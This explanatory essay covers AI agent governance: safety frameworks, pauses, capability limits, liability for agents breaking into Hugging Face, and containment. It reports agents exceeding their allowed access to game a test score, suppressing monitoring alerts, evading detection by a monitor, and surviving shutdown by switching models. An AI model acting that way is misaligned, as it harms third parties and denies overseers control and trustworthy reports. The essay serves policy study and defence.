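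It is hardest to argue that the agent has no harmful aim, because good behaviour in tests proves less than it seems to. If an agent has 3,000 chances to sabotage something and takes none, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. At one in 1,000, an agent that does 100,000 tasks a day would commit 100 acts of sabotage daily. The 95% estimate also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work.

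Developers can combine all three arguments, but this helps only if the arguments don't fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If the failures are independent, all three are wrong in one case in 1,000. But if half of each argument's failures come from a single shared cause, such as corrupted logs that all three rely on, they are all wrong in at least one case in 20. An assessor should therefore ask what evidence the arguments share before being reassured by having three.

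### What makes a promise binding

A company can change a voluntary framework whenever it likes, as Anthropic did in February. Several laws now make parts of these frameworks mandatory.

The EU's code of practice lists loss of control among the four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must decide in advance what level of each risk they will accept, and may proceed with a model only if its risks stay within those levels. This requirement is stronger than a duty to write a report, although each company still proposes its own levels.

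California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of that risk. They must publish any material change to the framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar framework duties from January 2027.

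These state laws leave the content of the thresholds largely to the developers, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. It can also write one document for the regulator and keep its more ambitious promises in another. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. OpenAI has divided its documents in a similar way, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI's pledge to pause at the critical level might therefore not be enforceable under SB 53, unless the company misled the public about keeping it. There is a reasonable case for two documents, since a company that could be fined for missing an ambitious goal might stop setting such goals. But each company should state clearly which of its promises are legally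 enforceable.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls this the first such state requirement. The value of an audit depends on what the auditor may question. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. A company could set its risk threshold so high that no model would ever reach it and still pass such a review, as long as it held the meetings and filed the reports its procedures required.

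Anthropic also plans outside reviews of its reasoning about risk. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and they should not depend entirely on AI developers for their income. A full review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review.

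Another approach is to place evaluators inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has begun doing this, and METR's finding about its speed came from a similar arrangement, in which researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff. Mowshowitz, who supports the idea, says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator needs to see alerts, test results and decisions to restart a model, but rarely needs the details of how the company trains it, so a law could require access to the first three and let the company keep its training details private.

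The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before they know what standards the auditors should apply. They could write contracts that extend the audits to the new standards once these exist.

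### Pauses and waiting periods

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and similar work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue.

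Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days at first.

Delaying one pretraining run postpones one model, and researchers can use the delay to improve their training methods. A waiting period applies to every model in turn, so its effects accumulate. Lifland (2026) estimates the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

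| Measure | Source | What it would delay | Median or modelled delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
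| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

By these estimates, each day of the training delay gains less than two hours, while each day of a permanent 14-day wait gains between one and nearly three days. The forecasts are very uncertain. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. The results for waiting periods assume that companies apply the waits throughout. A company could weaken the rule by making many small improvements and calling none of them a new frontier model.

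The forecasts also estimate only how much later dangerous abilities would arrive, whereas Anthropic says the delay is for improving security and alignment. If 100 people spend six weeks on that instead of on making models more capable, they do about 11 person-years of work. The delay could be worthwhile if that work leads to an important finding, even if dangerous abilities arrive only two or three days later.

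Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The company also decides when the work is good enough and which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. It had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. That is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An embedded evaluator could confirm the dates without publishing anything sensitive.

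The 14-day wait is also too short to cover Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a risky internal model. If both periods started on the same day, Anthropic could begin using the model to build its successor 16 days before the analysis was due. A 60-day wait would give people a month to read the analysis.

Amodei opposes a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that AI can be built safely. Lifland would prefer to pause research into more capable AI as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead.

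A slower pace may shrink the US lead over China less than people fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. When American developers slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy. This argument is strongest for delays in releasing models. Limits on computing power or on automated research would probably shrink the US lead, though ChinaTalk does not expect it to disappear.

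### Limits on capability

Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed a limit on capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the main condition would be that people can still monitor the model. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI left open who would enforce them.

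As the main measure it suggests perplexity, used alongside other tests. A language model predicts text one piece at a time, giving each possible next piece a probability. Perplexity is low if the model gave high probabilities to the pieces that actually came next. For *n* pieces with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = 1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Suppose a model gave the next three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

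The measure is useful partly because a developer can take it from the pretrained model, before months of further training, and because researchers already use it to forecast how capable a model will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR who prefers it to counting computing power alone, because much of the recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

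Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomes the proposal but objects that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and can make a model much more capable. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for some older OpenAI models. The last column is an index of overall ability that Anthropic uses internally.

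| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Developers who reached the limit could also keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards are a known source of unwanted goals. A limit meant to keep agents under control might therefore encourage the kind of training most likely to misalign them. Kaplan also objects that developers could easily game perplexity once they had a reason to.

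Comparing companies would be difficult even if they were honest. Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed the measure, accepts that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare. The published figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. An independent body could make cheating harder by measuring every company's models on a collection of text that it keeps secret, but this would not deal with reinforcement learning.

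Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up research. He would add embedded auditors and a waiting period. This combination is more convincing than any single number, but it is harder to turn into a rule, because someone still has to decide whether to stop if a model passes three tests and fails the fourth.

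The state laws set limits based on computing power, which also has drawbacks. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is California's threshold, and many took far fewer. A developer that has trained one model above the threshold still has to publish a framework, but duties that apply only to frontier models may miss many of the agents people use.

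### Whether a company will stop itself

Most of these instruments depend on a company stopping when its own rules require it, even if stopping is expensive. Some evidence suggests that companies will. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

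But these companies chose when to stop and for how long. Anthropic's earlier promise to pause would have applied even at an inconvenient time, and the company withdrew it before it had to pause for long. It said that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen. The six-week delay is also weak evidence of willingness to bear losses. Anthropic had released new models three weeks earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though some of that rise may have come from funds that had to buy the shares because the company was joining a stock index.

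Companies would have too little reason to stop even if they calculated the risk correctly. In an invented example, a pause costs a developer $1 billion and removes one chance in 1,000 of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected saving to the world is $10 billion, so the pause is well worth making. But the developer cannot lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $500 billion, its own expected saving is $500 million, half of what the pause costs. A conscientious leader might pause anyway, but a plan shouldn't depend on every company having such a leader. Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law can make every company comply.

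Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz asks how the company would find this out, since Amodei does not say what evidence would change his mind. The promise is a weaker commitment than a capability threshold because it has no stated test.

Some people who worked on safety inside the companies have lost confidence in them. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but considers current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left,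 calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). The September pause supports that reply, although the restart of the tests on 7 July counts against it.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio went further and published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy is in effect an argument for staying. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that rivals become much more interested in the practice once they learn they are losing candidates over it. Both arguments depend on companies fearing the loss of good staff, so a credible threat to leave may achieve more than leaving quietly or staying whatever happens. Resignations also do harm that the benefits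 of Bengio's advice must outweigh, because the frameworks rely on employees to question a test result, report a breach or object to restarting a model. If the people most likely to do so have left, outsiders may never learn that anyone should have objected.

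## Who is liable for what an agent does

A regulator can only write rules against dangers somebody has thought of. Before July 2026, few legislators would have proposed a rule against agents breaking into a company to find out how a test is marked. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, does not depend on regulators foreseeing the danger. A company that expects to pay for any harm its agents cause has a reason to look for dangers itself, and it usually knows its agents better than a regulator does.

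Under negligence, a company pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under vicarious liability, it pays for a wrong someone else committed while working for it, as an employer does for an employee.

American courts sometimes express reasonable care as a formula, which the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

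cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss.

Suppose that pausing a test would cost $200,000, and that without the pause there is a 5% chance of $10 million in damage. The expected loss is $500,000, which is more than the pause would cost, so continuing the test is negligent. A court needs all three figures to reach that verdict, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Under strict liability, the developer would owe the $10 million if the damage occurred, whether or not it had been negligent, so it has to compare the cost of pausing with the expected loss itself. It also has a reason to consider precautions that no court would think to ask about. But even a careful developer pays for accidents, which may discourage useful work.

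### Principals and agents

Lawyers and economists have long studied what goes wrong when one person, the principal, gives work to another, the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026, Notre Dame Law Review) applies their ideas to AI. Kolt draws on agency law without arguing that it already covers AI agents. The standard American summary of that law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, at least for now.

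Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user cannot easily tell beforehand whether the agent is capable of this, or afterwards whether it made the money honestly. The instruction doesn't specify which products or sales methods are acceptable, so the agent has to interpret it. A human agent would owe the user loyalty, but an AI agent might use the user's confidential data to train its developer's next model. It might also delegate work to other agents, which a human agent normally may not do without the principal's consent.

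Principals usually deal with these problems through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and Kolt doubts that any of them will work well on AI agents. A bonus does not motivate a system that does not value money. A developer could train an agent to want money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property has the same problem. Monitoring is expensive when agents work faster than people, and agents that monitor other agents can fail too. Enforcement is difficult because nobody can jail an agent, and shutting one down may be costly for a business that relies on it.

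Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty, so better incentives would target the wrong problem. This argument applies to an agent that misinforms customers about a company's policies, but not to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were very competent.

If penalties do not work on agents, they have to fall on people and companies. Kolt proposes three principles:

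- **Inclusivity:** agents should serve wider interests than those of their user.
- **Visibility:** identifiers, activity logs and better access for auditors should show what agents are doing.
- **Liability:** the law should divide responsibility among the developers, deployers and users of agents.

Ordinary agency law would be a poor model for deciding who is liable for an AI agent's actions, because it makes a principal's liability depend partly on how much control the principal has. A company could therefore reduce its liability by controlling its agents less. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. If a water utility's purchasing agent overspent because its account had no daily budget, the utility should probably pay. If the developer trained the agent in a way that rewarded splitting large orders to avoid approval, the developer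 should pay at least part.

Kolt also warns about copying the rule that agents with special skills must meet a higher standard of care. Large developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies that can afford less safety work.

A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner has some similar features. According to *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, providers would owe their users duties that no contract could waive, would have to keep records that users could review, and could not let an agent hand its authority to another agent without specific consent. These duties protect users, so they would not have helped Hugging Face, which was the victim of somebody else's agents.

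### A break-in that nobody ordered

While a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills, the agent might break into another company's computers although nobody told it to. This is essentially the Hugging Face case. Soon after the news broke, the law professor Weil examined it in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*

If an OpenAI employee had done the same to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired and trained that person carefully. But an AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so it commits no wrong for which the company could be vicariously liable.

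Legislators could change that by treating an agent's conduct like an employee's. Weil compares the developer's position to that of a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer is too rough at the door but not if the bouncer leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI would probably be liable for what the agents did, since they were pursuing a high test score, as it had asked. It would probably not be liable for an agent that pursued a goal of its own, acquired in training. Such a rule would therefore exempt developers from liability in some of the most worrying cases. Courts would also have to work out an agent's real aim, which investigators may be unable to do from a record of one bad action.

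To prove negligence, Hugging Face would have to show what reasonable care requires in testing a frontier model, that OpenAI fell short of it, and that this caused the harm. In July, Weil thought the best argument was that OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test, but he doubted that this was unreasonable. According to OpenAI's later account, the company restarted its tests on 7 July, after two alerts. This suggests a stronger argument, and a court could consider whether restarting was careful without needing a theory of AI alignment.

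An incident at Anthropic raises a similar question about liability. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems because a configuration error had left some tests connected to the internet. Courts have plenty of experience with such ordinary mistakes.

In the Hugging Face case, most of the duty falls on OpenAI, which developed the models, ran the test and received the warnings. A court might reduce the damages if it found that Hugging Face had neglected its own security. The duty would be harder to assign if an outside laboratory had run the test, because the laboratory would control the network but the developer would know more about the model.

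Weil favours the kind of strict liability that applies to people who keep wild animals. The owner of an escaped tiger pays for the harm it does, however good the fence was. Under this rule, Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, which OpenAI has largely admitted.

| Rule | What the victim or prosecutor must show | How it applies to the break-in |
|---|---|---|
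| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care that caused the harm | Arguable, especially after the restart on 7 July |
| Strict liability | That the agents caused the harm | Easy to show, if courts or legislators extend the rule to AI agents |
| Vicarious liability | A wrong committed in the course of the agent's work | Fails, because an agent has no legal duties |
| Federal hacking law | Intentional access without authorisation | Probably fails, because no person intended the access |
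| California's hacking law | Knowing access, or knowingly causing access, without permission | Before a court |

Any civil claim for damages also needs a victim who is willing to sue. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive wanted companies to be accountable for such mistakes, but said on 31 July that his company would not take legal action for now.

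### Hacking laws and intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law in the United States, dates from 1986 and requires prosecutors to show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. In July, nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit says he would not look to this law as it stands.

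The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) sees a possible way around this problem, because one provision of the act covers reckless damage. A company that turned off a model's safeguards and left it connected to outside networks might be reckless. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* replies that even this offence requires intentional access. The provision's wording supports this reading, since it punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and recklessly causes damage as a result.

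Another lawyer whom Johnson interviewed argues that, after several incidents, companies can no longer say they did not know that agents could break into computers. But knowing this is different from knowing that an agent is breaking into a particular computer now. The argument is more useful in a negligence case, where the question is whether a company should have foreseen the danger.

California's hacking law is somewhat broader because it also covers anyone who knowingly "causes" unauthorised access. On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group also relies on a second state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Barring that argument does not prove that OpenAI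 acted knowingly. The second law also concerns harm to the plaintiff, but the agents broke into Hugging Face, not the non-profit. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

### California's lawsuit and the calls for prison

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the break-in, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for information. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026), Bonta said that developers are legally responsible for ensuring their models do not carry out cyberattacks, even in testing.

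The investigation led to a lawsuit on 16 November. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for a danger to the public. He wants a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up any profits from risky ones. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) adds that the complaint describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has been transparent and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

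No court has yet tested the allegations. The suit concerns what OpenAI knew about its own safeguards, so it largely avoids the question of whether anyone intended a break-in. But it asks a judge to decide which safeguards a frontier laboratory needs, and the laboratories have not agreed on this.

The lawsuit is civil, and no prosecutor had brought criminal charges by 13 October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make such charges easier to bring. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would apply the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent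 could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Murphy says that heads of AI companies should face prison if they do not develop responsibly.

The words "had reason to know" matter because, if only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by not testing its agents for hacking ability. The threat of prison can deter an executive even when the possible harm is far more than the company could pay in damages. However, it also gives staff a strong reason not to write down their doubts about an alert, and investigators need those records.

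RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that heavy penalties would slow American developers in their race with China, and compares them to blaming a carmaker for a getaway car. The comparison works for misuse, where a criminal chose to use the agent, but no criminal was using the agent in the Hugging Face case. RedState is probably right that Congress will not act soon, since President Trump has repeatedly opposed new AI regulation. If the bill has not passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

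### Harm too large to pay for

Like a developer's own reasons to pause, the deterrent effect of liability stops growing once the damage exceeds what the developer is worth. A developer worth $500 billion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one, and a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to bring a claim.

In principle, courts could correct for this by awarding higher damages for small incidents that might have been large. Suppose that for every 1,000 break-ins costing $1 million each, there is one disaster costing $1 trillion, and the developer could pay only half of that. A court would then add $500 million to the damages for each small break-in to cover the other $500 billion. But nobody knows the real ratio. If there were a million small break-ins for each disaster, the right addition would be only $500,000, and a judge would have little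 basis for choosing between the two figures.

Insurance can help with harms between these extremes. It pays victims when a small company could not, and insurers have a reason to demand precautions, much as fire insurers ask for sprinklers. An insurer could, for example, refuse to cover a purchasing agent without a daily budget, or charge less if the deployer had practised shutting it down. This would spread good practice faster than lawsuits do. But if the insurer can't check the precautions, insurance may make companies less careful.

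Agents are also hard to insure because many companies may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. It expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is less than 1 in 500. But if they all come from one fault in one model, there will be no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The average is the same, but an insurer with $1 billion in reserve would face claims of $10 billion. It would probably exclude such losses or set a low limit on what it pays, leaving the largest risks uninsured.

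American law addresses a similar problem in the nuclear industry by requiring reactor operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if one of them has a serious accident. It also caps their total liability. A shared fund could suit the few developers of frontier models, because each would have a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. The cap is harder to defend, since victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above it.

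### Several agents, or nobody to sue

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the agents in the July attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Working out how much of the damage each agent did would be hopeless, but it is also unnecessary because they all belonged to OpenAI.

Liability is much harder to assign when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose a dozen firms' trading agents cause a market crash. Under the usual legal test, a firm caused the harm only if it would not have happened without that firm's conduct. If any 11 of the agents would have been enough to cause the crash, then on a strict reading no firm caused it. Courts have ways around this, such as holding each firm liable for the full loss and letting the firms divide it among themselves. Victims are then more likely to get their money, but the richest firm may pay for the others' mistakes.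 A negligence claim would still fail if every firm had taken reasonable care, and although agent identifiers can show which firms took part, they can't show whether any of them should have acted differently.

Open-weight models can leave a victim with nobody to sue. The person running the model may be anonymous, and its developer may be abroad, out of business or able to show that someone else removed the safeguards. A government could make developers liable for harm from changes they should have foreseen when they published the weights. Developers would then have a reason to be careful before releasing a model they could not recall. But a small developer might stop publishing even harmless models, because it could not limit what strangers did with them. A fund financed by a charge on developers would compensate victims, though it would not deter the person who ran the agent.

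### Whether liability discourages disclosure

The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the break-in, they would read like an indictment containing the defendant's "own confession of guilt". This was a good argument for holding OpenAI responsible, and California's complaint likewise cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. But other companies' lawyers may conclude that they should publish less. Anthropic found its three incidents in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the three victims had noticed nothing. Without that disclosure, those two might never have learned that they had grounds to sue.

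One remedy is to protect a developer's incident report without protecting the conduct it describes. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) notes that the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 already gives companies some protection from liability when they share information about vulnerabilities and incidents, and that a draft bill would renew it. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using a developer's incident report as evidence but still let them demand the underlying logs, and it should not excuse the developer from telling the victim.

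The law can also make it more expensive to conceal an incident. Suppose a developer would owe $10 million in damages if it disclosed an incident, and outsiders would have a one in five chance of discovering the incident if it didn't. Concealment then has an expected cost of only $2 million. For disclosure to be cheaper, the penalty for a concealed incident would have to exceed $50 million, five times the ordinary damages. If outsiders discovered half of all concealed incidents, the penalty would only have to exceed twice the ordinary damages.

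## Containing an agent that no longer obeys

Damages can compensate a victim afterwards, but they don't stop an agent that is still running. The obvious remedy is to switch it off, which usually works because most agents run on known machines for a known customer. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping an AI system in one building or data centre "could be trivially easy". Someone can unplug it or block its internet access. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out three conditions for this to work: people identify the dangerous activity in time, it is happening on machines they can reach, and stopping it doesn't create a greater hazard.

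### What a running agent depends on

An agent's model and its scaffolding often run on different machines, which may belong to different companies. The law professor Thinh Nguyen told USA Today that the scaffolding may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if it loses its usual one. If a developer cut off a faulty purchasing agent's access to its model, the agent might use a competitor's model to keep placing orders. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the internet would be certain to stop such an agent. This is too pessimistic about ordinary agents, since a supplier's system will refuse orders from a cancelled account whichever model writes them, but it is a fair warning about an agent that can obtain new accounts.

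The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice on the subject on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* reports that one of the advice's main points is that an emergency stop may have to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the computers that run their models, as well as end the agents' processes. Stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent, so someone has to check which payments are still pending.

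Gruetzemacher's "survival dependencies" are a useful guide for the most serious cases. There are at least five, which Gruetzemacher lists roughly in order of how much their loss would harm people: data centres, networks, robots, factories, and the generation and distribution of power. An AI system could survive in one region with some of them, but would need all five to operate worldwide. It needs electricity every second, new chips every few years, and robots only if people refuse to maintain its machines.

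Containment targets these dependencies because responders can cut off an agent's electricity without understanding its goals, but doing so can also cut off electricity that people need.

### Matching the response to the danger

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Each class has different measures for accidental cases and for adversarial ones, in which a system works against its overseers.

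| Class | Scale of the response | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI systems against it | Automatic stops, sealed environments, compulsory human approval |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks |
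| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Turning off power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

The classes describe what it takes to stop an agent, not how much damage it has done. An agent could cripple thousands of companies from one server and still need only a Class 0 response. There may be few cases between Class 0 and Class 1. Gruetzemacher expects that a system that has spread beyond one data centre will usually have spread to many, so officials should not count on escalating their response gradually from one site to two or three.

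Gruetzemacher proposes that a measure becomes justified once the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the measure would do. This keeps the response in proportion, but officials should consider the damage the measure would prevent rather than the damage already done. Suppose that cutting a region's networks would cost $5 billion, and that there is a 10% chance that the agent will otherwise do $100 billion of damage. Cutting the networks would prevent $10 billion of damage on average, so officials should do it even if the agent has done only $1 million of damage so far. Waiting until the damage reached $5 billion would lose most of the benefit of noticing early.

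### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which stop a process automatically and are quick to reset, suit accidental cases. Stock exchanges have used them for decades. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in American shares stops for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it stops until the next day. The halt begins without anyone having to find out why prices are falling. In March 2020 the breaker tripped on four days, and each time trading resumed after 15 minutes.

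A badly chosen threshold can make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four days, partly because investors seem to have hurried to sell before the halt. Regulators suspended it that week. Trading agents that knew the threshold could rush to sell much faster than people did.

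When a measurement in a nuclear reactor leaves its safe range, control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so the rods drop if the power fails. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers for AI to work the same way, so that a system disconnects if its breaker stops working.

A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, would apply this principle to computing power. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes chips that would stop working without a valid authorisation. Officials could stop a rogue system by not renewing its licences, even if they didn't know where its chips were. But the chips would have to withstand sophisticated tampering, and every country with access to the most advanced chips would have to take part. The scheme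 would also do little about the chips people already own.

A hospital that stops its scheduling agent needs staff who can take over the appointments, or the stop may hurt patients. A nuclear reactor can likewise be dangerous after it is stopped, because its fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of the full-power amount, and needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami knocked out their cooling and three of them melted down.

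A breaker also needs a reliable trigger. Anthropic tested a monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Axios reports that it caught only eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 in all ten runs. An automatic stop that relied on this monitor would have missed those 20 too. It is safer to use triggers such as the number of payments in an hour or the amount of data leaving a network, which don't require anyone to judge what an agent is trying to do.

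### Escalating measures

If a breaker resets while an adversarial system is still running, the system can try again, and may have learned from its first attempt. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends a ladder of increasingly severe measures, an idea from Cold War nuclear strategy. Responders might begin by isolating one system, then disrupt networks, and finally shut down infrastructure. Each step needs approval from a higher authority and stays in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

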